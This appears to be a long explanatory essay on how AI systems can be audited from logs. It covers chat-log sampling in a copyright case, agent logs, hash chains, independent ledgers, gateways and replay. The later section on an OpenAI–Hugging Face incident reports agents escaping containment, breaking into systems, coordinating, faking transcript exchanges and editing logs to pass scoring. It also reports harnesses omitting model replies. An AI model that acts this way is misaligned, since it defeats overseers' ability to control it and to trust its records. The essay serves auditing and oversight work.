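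An auditor would agree with the judges about the method, whatever she thought about privacy. If OpenAI ran the search, the party under examination would be choosing the evidence. The publishers also wouldn't see the chats that the search didn't match, so they couldn't check what it had missed.

Twenty million chats are a small share of ChatGPT's traffic but a very large sample. If none of them contained a copied article, the publishers could put the rate of copying below 3 ÷ 20,000,000, or about one chat in 6.7 million. If the sample represented the 1.4 billion conversations they first asked for, at most about 210 of those would contain a copied article.

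In a July 2026 motion, publishers including the Times, the Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations so that nobody could search them (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also allege that OpenAI replaced millions of the logs they requested with others, and removed so much text from the rest that the logs became unusable. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that complete logs would have shown systematic copying.

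These are one side's claims. OpenAI has denied an earlier accusation that it destroyed data in the case, saying that a change the Times requested wiped only a folder structure on a temporary drive. It also accuses the Times of deleting evidence of the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models.

If the publishers are right about the substitutions, the size of the sample does not make it representative. Suppose a provider replaced one log in ten, and the replaced logs were the chats most likely to contain copied articles. The remaining 18 million genuine logs would support a precise conclusion, but only about chats less likely to contain copied articles.

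Deployment logs also depend on which filters were running. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). An average over chats from before and after the filter would not describe either version of the product.

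### Copies that the provider does not write

The customer's purchase ledger revealed the missing repair job. API customers can keep a similar record, because their software sends each prompt and receives each response. If a customer stores both, an auditor can take a sample of the customer's entries and check that each one appears in the provider's log.

Whether a copy is independent evidence depends partly on whose software writes it. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes logs of Gemini API calls that belong to the customer, who can switch them off or have them deleted after 7, 14, 28 or 55 days. Google's systems write these logs, so they are not an independent record for an audit of Google, although they might be for an audit of the customer. The same is true of a chat history that a user downloads from ChatGPT. A screenshot is independent of the provider but easy to fake.

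Researchers have also asked people to donate conversations. For WildChat, the Allen Institute for AI collected about a million chats by offering free access to ChatGPT's models to people who agreed to let it keep their conversations. The chats passed through the institute's own service, so it had a record that OpenAI did not control. Auditors can use such a collection to prove that particular responses occurred and to find realistic test prompts. They can't use it to calculate a failure rate for all users, because people who trade their privacy for free access are unlikely to be typical.

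Billing records could cover far more traffic than stored text does. Providers usually charge API customers by the token, so they have to count tokens even when they never store the customer's text. OpenAI classifies billing information and usage statistics as "system data" that does not contain customer content. The comparison that follows is an inference from how these services charge, and the providers' policies do not describe anyone making such a comparison.

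Suppose a provider billed for 1,200,000 requests in March, but its log for that month holds only 1,150,000. The auditor can ask the provider to explain the other 50,000. If 45,000 came from customers with zero-retention contracts and users deleted 3,000, then 2,000 remain unexplained. She now knows the total number of requests and the size of each gap in the log, although she can't read the missing responses.

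Customers have a reason to complain if a provider bills them for requests they did not make, but little reason to complain about requests it forgot to bill, so they would help catch only extra requests in the count. Revenue gives a rougher check for missing requests, because it includes customers' fees and a financial auditor examines it. The check is rough because prices vary. For example, OpenAI adds 10 per cent for processing some newer models in a chosen region, and Google takes up to 50 per cent off for developers who let it use their data. The method works poorly for consumer chat, because monthly subscriptions and free accounts produce no charge per request. A developer's own internal use of a model may also never be billed.

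### Which claims about events the logs can settle

Zhao's rule for claims about agents also applies to chats. One authentic exception contradicts a claim that something never happened, but supporting the claim requires a complete record.

| Claim | What would settle it | Can current logs do so? |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant gave this user this answer on 3 March" | The log entry, ideally with the user's own copy | Yes, if the entry still exists |
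| "The assistant explained how to make a poison at least once in March" | One authentic chat | Yes, if it did and the chat survives |
| "At most 0.1 per cent of saved March chats contained such an explanation" | A random sample of those chats and reliable scoring | Yes, for saved chats only |
| "The assistant never gave such an explanation in March" | Every response, including those in deleted chats | They can refute it but not confirm it |
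| "Every answer in March came from the version we tested" | A version identifier in each entry and a list of versions that outsiders can check | Seldom |
| "Nobody used our downloadable model to write malware" | Logs from every machine that ran it | They can refute it at most |

Deleting logs makes the sweeping claims in this table harder to refute if they are false, without making them easier to prove if they are true. A provider that stores no logs will never find a chat in its own files that contradicts its claims. Users' copies limit that advantage a little, but they are often the only other record of text answers. When a model sends an email or makes a payment, another party's computer may also record it.

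## Logs of AI agents and the need for an independent second record

An agent's emails and payments usually leave a record with someone else, so they are more like the repair company's transactions than anything else AI systems do.

An agent works in a loop. The harness, the software that runs the agent, gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as a request to email a certain file to a certain address. The harness carries out the call, returns the result to the model and waits for the next call. Each call is a separate event with a time and details, so an auditor could sample a year's emails as she would a year's sales. Some reported figures, such as the number of external emails an agent sent in March, would also be counts of individual entries.

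*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes logging "policy-relevant actions", which include tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and task handoffs to other agents. It leaves the exact list to each organization, so a log that is complete by one company's rules may omit actions that another company records.

### Coverage and fidelity

Nian and colleagues measure such a log in two ways. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all:

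coverage = relevant actions in the log ÷ relevant actions taken

Record fidelity is the average share of the necessary details that the log preserves for the actions it does contain.

If an agent took 40 relevant actions and its log contains 38 of them, coverage is 95 per cent. To reconstruct each action, the auditor needs the tool, the recipient, the content, the time and who approved it. If the log gives only the tool and the time, fidelity is 40 per cent. The auditor can tell, for example, that the agent sent an email at 10:02, but not what it sent or to whom.

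The auditor can assess fidelity by reading the log, but she can't calculate coverage from it because it doesn't include the figure of 40. Using only the log, she would divide 38 by 38 and get 100% coverage.

Missing details can make a rule impossible to check. If a company requires approval for payments above 1,000 but its log omits the amounts, the log can't show whether the agent obeyed, no matter how many entries it has. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record, which is different from finding compliance or a violation.

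A log that contains only successful actions can also mislead. In one example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the email that went out can't judge whether the agent corrected a mistake or worked around the rule.

### The harness as the only writer

In most agent systems, the harness that runs the agent also writes the log. An auditor with only that log is like one who has a repair company's books but no records from its customers or bank.

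*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search the public source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The model found none. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only a log that the framework itself wrote. A second model, from another company, also found none and gave the same rating for 15 of the 16 frameworks. Human annotators checked some of the study's other ratings but not these. The study left out products without public code, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, whose developers may keep better records internally.

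A log kept by a single party can be incomplete even if that party is honest. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found replies missing for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The harness never carried out the rejected calls, so the log might still list everything the agent did. But an auditor could not tell from it what the model had tried to do in those calls, such as delete a folder.

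### What a hash chain can prove

Many developers offer a tamper-evident log as an audit trail. The usual method is the hash chain, which can also protect training logs. Each entry stores a fingerprint of the one before it, so if someone later changes the recipient in entry 5, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 6. They could update entry 6, but then its fingerprint would not match the copy in entry 7, and so on to the end of the log.

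Someone who controls the whole log can change it and recalculate every entry, so an auditor needs an earlier fingerprint that this person could not alter to detect the changes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that publishes one fingerprint for each batch of entries on a public blockchain. In the paper's tests, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering of entries, with no false alarms. It added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events cost $2.30.

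The system protects the integrity of its record, meaning that nobody has changed it since it was written. Completeness is not a goal. The paper states that the system guarantees the integrity of recorded events, "not that all events reach the recorder". It also warns that if an intruder takes over the machine, the system can't guarantee that new entries are true.

An action that was never logged leaves no gap in the chain. The repair company's auditor could notice the missing invoice 1042 because the company had numbered it before someone removed it. A log entry gets its number only when the harness writes it. If the harness sends an email without writing an entry, the next action it logs becomes entry 1042 and links correctly to entry 1041.

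Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then made aider write false records while it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

The result is expected from how a hash chain works. Adding a digital signature would not help either, because a harness can sign a false entry as easily as a true one. If a company signs an old log, the signature also doesn't show whether the log was changed before it was signed.

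### Making a claim that records can settle

Zhao, also a co-author of *Auditable Agents*, calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must be able to obtain those records. She and the company should agree on the rule before she opens them, so that neither can choose a convenient rule afterwards.

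He allows three verdicts on a claim that every action in a period followed a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action broke the policy. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the record that would have settled the matter.

The third verdict prevents the auditor from treating an empty file as a sign that nothing went wrong, or as proof of wrongdoing. It also gives the company something specific to fix.

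Zhao's main argument compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sends emails A and B, both with approval. In the other, it also sends email C without approval and leaves C out of its log. The log is identical in both histories, so any rule that relies on the log alone must give them the same verdict. Since "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

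The same argument applies to any spotless log that the agent's own side wrote, since there could always be another unrecorded email. Publishing the log's fingerprint doesn't change this, because if email C was never in the log, the fingerprint is the same whether or not the email was sent.

Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it because, as with chats, one authentic exception is enough. When the violation is the absence of something, such as an approval, the auditor also needs a complete record of approvals for the relevant time. To support the claim, she needs evidence that would have revealed any violation, and the agent's own log can't provide it.

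This proof assumes that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them, and that the independent writers are accurate. Real records can violate both assumptions. The proof also gives only necessary conditions, so a second record does not guarantee that the auditor can support the claim.

### A month of email

Zhao applies the method to an invented law or consulting firm whose agent summarizes documents and emails them to people outside the firm. The firm says "a person approves every external email". He created the records for teaching and did not run an agent.

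The firm's statement is too vague to check, since it names no period or policy. Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026. Under version 3 of the firm's policy, each of these needs a grant, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out.

The evidence comes from the agent's log, the authorization server that issues grants, and the mail gateway that all outgoing email must pass through. Different parts of the firm run them.

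At first, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which allows the agent to email any address and includes an approval step. The configuration describes only what the agent could do, so the auditor cannot tell whether the claim about March is true.

She then gets the logs and examines one email. The authorization server recorded that a user approved a grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later. The recipient and the attachment's fingerprint match in all three records. This email complied, but the claim covers every such email in March.

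A second email went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log shows that the user confirmed it in the chat window, but the server's log has no grant for it. If the server's log is complete for the period when someone could have issued the grant, this email alone contradicts the claim about March.

The auditor knows only that the agent's interface recorded a confirmation under the user's account, which does not count as approval under the policy. She can't conclude that the user didn't want to send the email. The policy requires a grant because someone other than the agent records it. Even a valid grant would not show that the user had read the attachment.

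For a third email, the agent's log lists no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The auditor can't tell whether there was never a grant or whether the record of it was lost with the log. She records the verdict for this email as undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

Finally, the auditor verifies the agent's signed, hash-chained log, and it passes. But the gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, and the log has only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, or the log may have lost an entry. The gateway records the account but not the program that sent the email, so a person using the same account may also have sent it. The fourth email has no grant, but the auditor can't yet say that the agent sent it.

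A financial auditor would object that the firm runs all three systems. Zhao treats the gateway and the authorization server as independent because other teams control them. That is reasonable if the auditor doubts only the agent and the people who run it. If she doubts the firm's management, she needs records from outside the firm, most obviously those on the recipients' mail servers. She had the same reason to ask the repair company's customers what they had bought.

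The method also works best for policies that software can check. An auditor can match a grant to an email by comparing a few fields, but checking a rule such as "the agent discloses no identifying information" requires someone to read and interpret the message.

### Reading the log more carefully

Dai and colleagues tested whether an experienced reader could spot a false log without a second record. They used five harnesses and 14 programming tasks, each lasting at most seven minutes. AI models read the logs, along with two items that the harness had not written: the output of a failing test before the run and the changes to the code afterwards. Human volunteers did some of the same tests.

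Three AI models correctly named the fault in 91, 81 and 74 per cent of the runs when they had the logs, but in no more than 17 per cent when they saw only the finished code.

The readers were much worse at detecting changes to the logs. The researchers copied 115 logs and made one alteration to each copy. They removed an item, changed one (for example, so that a failing test appeared to pass) or added something that had never happened. They kept improving the alterations until a strong AI model could no longer pick out the altered copy when it saw both side by side. Each reader then judged the originals and the copies separately.

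| Reader | Altered logs it identified as altered | Unaltered logs it wrongly called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49 per cent | 5 per cent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Human panel, by majority of three | 37 per cent | 10 per cent |

Gemini's 85 per cent detection rate comes with many false warnings. If someone had altered 100 of an auditor's 1,000 logs, Gemini would flag 85 of the altered logs and 378 of the unaltered ones, so more than four in five of its warnings would be false. Claude would produce only 45 false warnings but would miss 51 altered logs. An auditor could use either model to choose which logs to investigate first, but not to certify a log as genuine.

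The models also overestimated how well their evidence was supported. They had to quote the passages they based their answers on and mark whether anything other than the agent's own statements supported each one. The researchers found such support for 69 per cent of Claude's quotations, but Claude marked about 87 per cent as supported. The other two models overestimated by 46 and 55 percentage points. Even the supported quotations came mostly from tool output that the harness itself had recorded.

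Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked the models directly whether aider's logs were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 honest logs. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 11 of the 14 honest ones. Claude did much better with invented sentences, rejecting all 14 of those logs, perhaps because a false statement gives a reader something to question. DeepSeek rejected 11 of those 14, the same number as among the honest logs, so its answers did not distinguish the two.

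### A log outside the harness

Dai and colleagues then built an independent record of the same runs, which they call a ledger. Any harness has to send requests to the model and act on its surroundings, so they placed separate logging software at both points. One part recorded every request to the model and every reply, and the other recorded each program the harness started and each file it changed. The harness could not write to this log, and its only network connection ran through the logging software.

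They checked the two logs against each other. Anything found only in the outside log was a possible omission, and anything found only in the harness's log was a possible invention or alteration. They used simple rules for the comparison, so it did not depend on a reader's judgement. The rules exempted text that a harness may legitimately add, such as its own error messages.

| Test | False logs found | Honest logs wrongly flagged |
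|---|---|---|
| aider, made to write falsely as it ran | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| Runs used to develop the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| New runs with a second model, five log formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the original exemptions, 1 of 115 with the later ones |
| New runs with a third model, three harnesses, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two harnesses, run later under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

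The researchers added some exemptions to the third test after reading the logs. Many of the 37 false alarms occurred because a harness never sends the last tool output of a run back to the model, so the output never reached that part of the outside log. Exempting such output was sensible, but after these changes the figure of 1 in 115 no longer measured how the rules would perform on unfamiliar logs.

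The fourth test is better evidence because the researchers set the rules before running it. It produced no false alarms in 84 logs, which puts the upper limit on the false alarm rate at about 3.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, calculated as for the evaluation tests. That calculation assumes the logs are independent, but they came from repeated runs of 14 tasks, so the true uncertainty is larger. The comparison also flagged omissions in 15 of these logs, which the researchers don't count as false alarms because SWE-agent had left out replies.

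The operator, meaning whoever runs the system, could rewrite both logs. Dai and colleagues therefore asked the model's provider for its stored copies of all 708 model calls in the fourth test, and the copies matched the outside log exactly. This is close to getting a bank statement directly from the bank. However, providers keep API traffic only briefly, if at all, so an auditor who wants this confirmation has to ask early.

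### What the outside log misses

An outside log of messages shows that the model or harness sent a message, but not that the message was true. In an experiment, software changed a failing test result to a passing one before it reached the model or the harness's log. The false result then appeared in both the harness's log and the outside log, and an AI reader with access to the outside log accepted it as true.

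The outside log of programs revealed the lie because it had separately recorded the code that a test program returns when a test fails. The comparison caught all 11 runs in which there was a failing result to change and raised no alarm in 14 honest runs. An auditor who relied only on copies of the model's messages, including the provider's, would have missed all 11.

The outside log also has gaps. The check for invented entries doesn't cover the prompts that the harness writes, because no other record confirms them. If the harness alters the last tool output of a run, the auditor can compare it only with the program's exit code, which won't reveal a changed file name or number. Dai and colleagues asked an AI model that knew the rules to invent entries that would pass, and they fixed the weakness it found. A developer who wanted to deceive an auditor could look for others.

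The experiments were also small, with short programming tasks in a sealed environment and one research group acting as operator. An agent on an employee's laptop has many more ways to reach the outside world. If it can use a personal email account that bypasses the logging software, the two logs can agree perfectly and still omit that account, just as the repair company's cash book omitted its undisclosed bank account.

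### Gateways and receipts

Recording an action before it happens can prevent some omissions. *Airlock* (2026) describes a system that keeps its log outside the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent runs. The system opens a new secure web connection only after it has stored a record of that connection in a protected log elsewhere, so an agent that avoids the log can't connect by that route. The system delays connections because they can't be undone, but it doesn't make file operations wait.

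The network entries give the time and destination of a connection but not what the agent sent. They would be enough to check a claim that the agent never contacted a certain website. To check the firm's email policy, the auditor needs the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, which she would still have to get from the mail gateway. The fingerprint lets her match an attachment to its approval without reading it, which limits how much a second record intrudes on privacy.

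Digital receipts can serve the same purpose as the repair company's signed job sheets, but their value depends on who signs them. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which the software that carries out a tool call signs a receipt with a key that the model doesn't have. If the model claims to have searched a mailbox and no receipt exists, the claim is false. This is a good way to catch a model that invents tool calls, but the operator's software still writes every receipt and could fail to issue one.

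*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an action should sign a receipt for it, rather than the agent or the operator's own systems. A bank's receipt for a payment instruction is much stronger evidence than one from the agent that sent it. However, every receiving service would have to cooperate, and many have no reason to. The auditor would also need to get the receipts from the services or from a public log, because an operator who collected them could hide unfavorable ones.

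Until receipts of this kind are common, a gateway is the more practical choice. Zhao advises companies to route important actions through a component that the agent does not control and to routinely reconcile its log with the agent's. He also suggests that buyers offered "tamper-proof logs" ask which record the agent doesn't write, a more useful question than how strong the encryption is.

### Costs and lost entries

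A gateway adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report results for Aegis, which checks each tool call against a company's rules before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. Across 1,000 calls, the median added delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 95 per cent of calls were delayed by no more than 14.7 milliseconds. Language models typically take 1 to 30 seconds to reply, so users would not notice. Aegis also wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls, which could matter more to a busy office than the delay. Some of these researchers built Aegis, and nobody has yet used it in a complete audit.

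Storage is also manageable. Dai and colleagues' outside log needed to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checked. Their implementation used 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the researchers kept every copy.

Ordinary software faults may be a greater problem. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system that checks an agent's actions and logs each decision. The log was complete when the system handled one action at a time, but it lost 9.66 per cent of entries when two processes wrote to it at once, 21.93 per cent with four and 31.32 per cent with eight. Making the processes take turns eliminated the losses, but writing each entry took about 4.5 times as long. The software also skipped damaged lines without warning, so a company might never learn that its log was incomplete.

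Jing's log belonged to the system that checked the agent, and a company might keep its second record in such a system. If a gateway lost a tenth of its log entries and the agent's log was perfect, an auditor who compared the two logs for 1,000 emails would find about 100 that appeared only in the agent's log, and the agent would seem to have made them up. A mismatch shows that at least one record is wrong but not which one, so the auditor would have to ask some of the recipients whether the emails had arrived.

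## Whether reconstructed behavior counts as audit evidence

Suppose a fire destroys the repair company's sales ledger. The auditor still has last year's closing receivables of 200,000, the bank's list showing 850,000 received from customers, and letters in which customers confirm that they owe 250,000. Credit sales must therefore have been

250,000 + 850,000 − 200,000 = 900,000

This figure matches the one in the lost ledger and, like it, omits the hidden job for 40,000, which never reached any of the three records. It is also only a total, so the auditor can't tell from it which jobs made up the 900,000 or whether a particular job took place.

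People who audit AI systems often start without a complete record because nobody kept one. They can piece events together from surviving logs, rerun the model, study its outputs without any logs, or prompt the model for an explanation of its behavior. Audit standards require the resulting information to be relevant to the claim and reliable enough to support it.

### Piecing events together from surviving logs

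In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards but intended to keep the AI agents away from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's.

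Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. A detailed timeline followed, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

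| Investigators | Main records | Who wrote the records |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 17,600 agent actions, recovered from an outside computer that the agents had taken over, and Hugging Face's own platform logs | The agents, and Hugging Face's systems |
| OpenAI | Alerts and stored data from its research systems, and files that the agents had left in an outside account | OpenAI's systems, and the agents |
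| METR and Redwood | A copy of the message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning | The agents wrote the messages, OpenAI's software recorded them and the transcripts, and OpenAI supplied both |

The link between the two companies' records is especially valuable because the agents wrote or influenced much of this material themselves. When Hugging Face published its first report, it did not know which model had attacked it. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion, and that its own investigation had found OpenAI's server name and the same outside account. Two organizations with different interests had separately recorded the same details, much as the repair company and its customer both record a sale.

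The match established whose agents were responsible, but not what they were trying to do. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to pass anyway. Hugging Face had presented its view as an inference, and its logs could not have settled the question.

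#### How much was missing

METR checked the completeness of its material with a test familiar to financial auditors. It picked messages at random from the message board and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. OpenAI's initial set contained about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of 15 sampled messages about the attack, METR could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then provided a much larger set, which it found with a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

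METR drew another 100 messages. It found the writer and the exact action for 93 of them, only the likely writer for six, and nothing for one. It concluded that the agents in its set had written well over 95 per cent of the messages, and that the transcripts held a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The kind of calculation used to set bounds in evaluation tests shows how far a sample of 100 could be off. Finding no writer for one message is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.7 per cent, and finding no exact action for seven is compatible with a rate of up to about 13 per cent. The sample therefore only just supports the conclusion about who wrote the messages, and the 90 per cent figure could be a few points too high.

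There is a larger gap that this test could not find. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for the message board, and METR sampled from the same board, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would probably be missing from both. To find such an agent, an investigator would have to start from the 17,600 actions on Hugging Face's side and trace a sample of them into the transcripts.

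Some messages may also have disappeared before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR saw agents try and fail to delete or edit messages, and it thought serious alteration unlikely. But by the time OpenAI made the copy, agents had gained administrator access to the server that held the board.

#### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

The agents had a reason to tamper with their own transcripts. They expected a scoring program to read the transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the answer in a forbidden way. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

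METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, with faked exchanges in which an agent appeared to run one command while something else happened. In one, the agent issued a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes it found were small, obvious trials. METR searched for subtler ones and found none, but that search missed a fake it already knew about, so 96 is a minimum.

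Agents also tried to rewrite their history by editing log files they could reach, but these were only local copies. OpenAI's software separately stored the transcripts that METR read, and METR found no sign that an agent had changed earlier entries in them. This somewhat supports keeping a log outside the agent's control, although the faked exchanges still appeared in those transcripts.

#### Estimated times and AI readers

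The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see the real time, such as in a web server's reply, and assumed that the steps in between were evenly spaced.

METR then hid each of about 139,000 known times and estimated it from its neighbors. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so this test probably understates the error elsewhere. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and METR's estimates agreed with them to within a few minutes. This check is small but more useful, because METR had not used those times to build its estimates.

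Timing errors matter most when the order of events is in dispute. METR found three agents that seemed to have faked an exchange earlier than the agent whose method later spread. It could not rule out that its own timestamps had put them in the wrong order.

Nobody could read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, for most of the reading. One AI reader missed a large part of the data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarized an agent's change to a Hugging Face file without making clear that the change was malicious and misleadingly labelled. AI readers had already proved unreliable in the experiments on altered agent logs. METR corrected the errors it noticed, expected that others remained, and could not rule out that GPT-5.6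 Sol had deliberately misled it.

#### Who controlled the investigation

OpenAI set the period that METR could investigate and agreed with METR on the seven questions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

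METR also disclosed that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It said this had affected judgement calls in the drafting and redaction, but not its substantive conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have. METR reasonably considered OpenAI unusually forthcoming, since OpenAI twice invited the team back and supplied more data when the first sets proved incomplete.

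Even with these limits, the investigation gives strong evidence that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and that hundreds of them cooperated. The figure of 700 is weaker because it comes from an AI classifier applied to transcripts. This material does not rule out that agents outside the set also took part in the attack.

The logs are weaker evidence of what such agents would do next time. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in. But these agents were reading one another's messages, so they were far from 533 independent trials. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations to examine whether an agent would have behaved even worse in other circumstances. METR's agreement with OpenAI left that question out. Answering it would require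 new runs of the model, and METR could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and restricted after the incident.

### Running the model again

An auditor who adds up the repair company's customer balances a second time should get 250,000 again. If she gets a different total, someone has made a mistake. Reperformance depends on this expectation that repeating the work will give the same result.

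Language models often give different answers to identical requests. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks among them partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should in theory produce identical answers.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that sending the same request to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. The request was for information about the physicist Richard Feynman. According to Suiche's *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, all the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight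 gave it as New York City.

As with recalculated training steps, the differences begin with rounding, which makes the result depend on the order of the arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab traced the changes in order, for answers from a language model, to the way servers group requests. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number in each batch changes with traffic, which changes the order of the arithmetic. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because a chip's parallel processors finished at unpredictable moments, but the lab found that this was seldom the explanation. Willison (2025) found the argument convincing and quotes its conclusion that servers using other kinds of chip have the same problem.

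An auditor can send the same request a user sent and get a different answer because fewer people are online. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and version of the GPUs running a model can also change its answers. The effect is strongest in models that write out long reasoning, where a tiny difference near the beginning can change the rest of the reasoning and the final answer.

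Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the result no longer depended on the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers were then the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that this increased the time for a test job from 26 seconds to 42, about 62 per cent. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, that runs 34 per cent slower on average. This version also lets a user fix the random seed for each request, so that answers can be repeatable above temperature zero.

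#### A repeat or a new sample

Re-running software of this kind can repeat a logged calculation if the auditor has the same weights, the full input (including any instructions the user didn't see), the settings, the seed, and hardware that rounds in the same way. If the new answer matches the log word for word, she has good evidence that this model gives this answer to this input.

If a log records an input in March, a matching replay doesn't show the auditor that anyone sent it then. A company could write a harmless question today, run the model, and add the result to an old log, and the replay would still match. Similarly, checking the arithmetic on an invoice doesn't show that the repair took place. A replay also can't recover a conversation that the log omits.

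If any of the conditions is missing, the re-run is a new sample from the range of answers the model might give. Suppose a user complains that an assistant gave her dangerous advice, and the assistant gives that advice in 2 per cent of its responses to her prompt. An auditor who tries the prompt 50 times has a 36 per cent chance of never seeing the advice (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), so failing to reproduce it would be poor evidence that the user was lying. Reproducing it would show that the complaint is plausible, but would not confirm that the user received the advice.

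To reconstruct an agent's behavior, an auditor also has to restore its environment. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were responding to messages from hundreds of other agents, to websites, and to computers that sometimes reset. The auditor could feed the logged messages and tool results back to the model in their original order and see whether it takes the same next step. But if one of those results was fake, the model will respond to it as it did before.

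#### Checking a logged answer without repeating it

An auditor can avoid much of the problem by checking the logged answer token by token. She gives the model the logged prompt and the first 102 tokens of the answer, and looks at the probabilities it assigns to the 103rd. She then adds the 103rd token from the log and does the same for the 104th, and so on. In practice, software does this for the whole answer at once.

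Each check starts from the logged text, so a small rounding difference no longer changes everything that follows. At temperature zero, each logged token should be the one the model rates most probable, or almost tied with it. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace would pass. An answer from a different model would usually include many tokens to which the stated model gives a low probability.

*DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) extended the idea to answers that involve random choices. If the company and the auditor use the same seed, the auditor can work out which token the company's software should have picked each time and measure how far the log departs from it. In the paper's tests, about 300 tokens were enough to tell almost perfectly whether a provider had substituted a cheaper copy of the model with its weights rounded to four bits.

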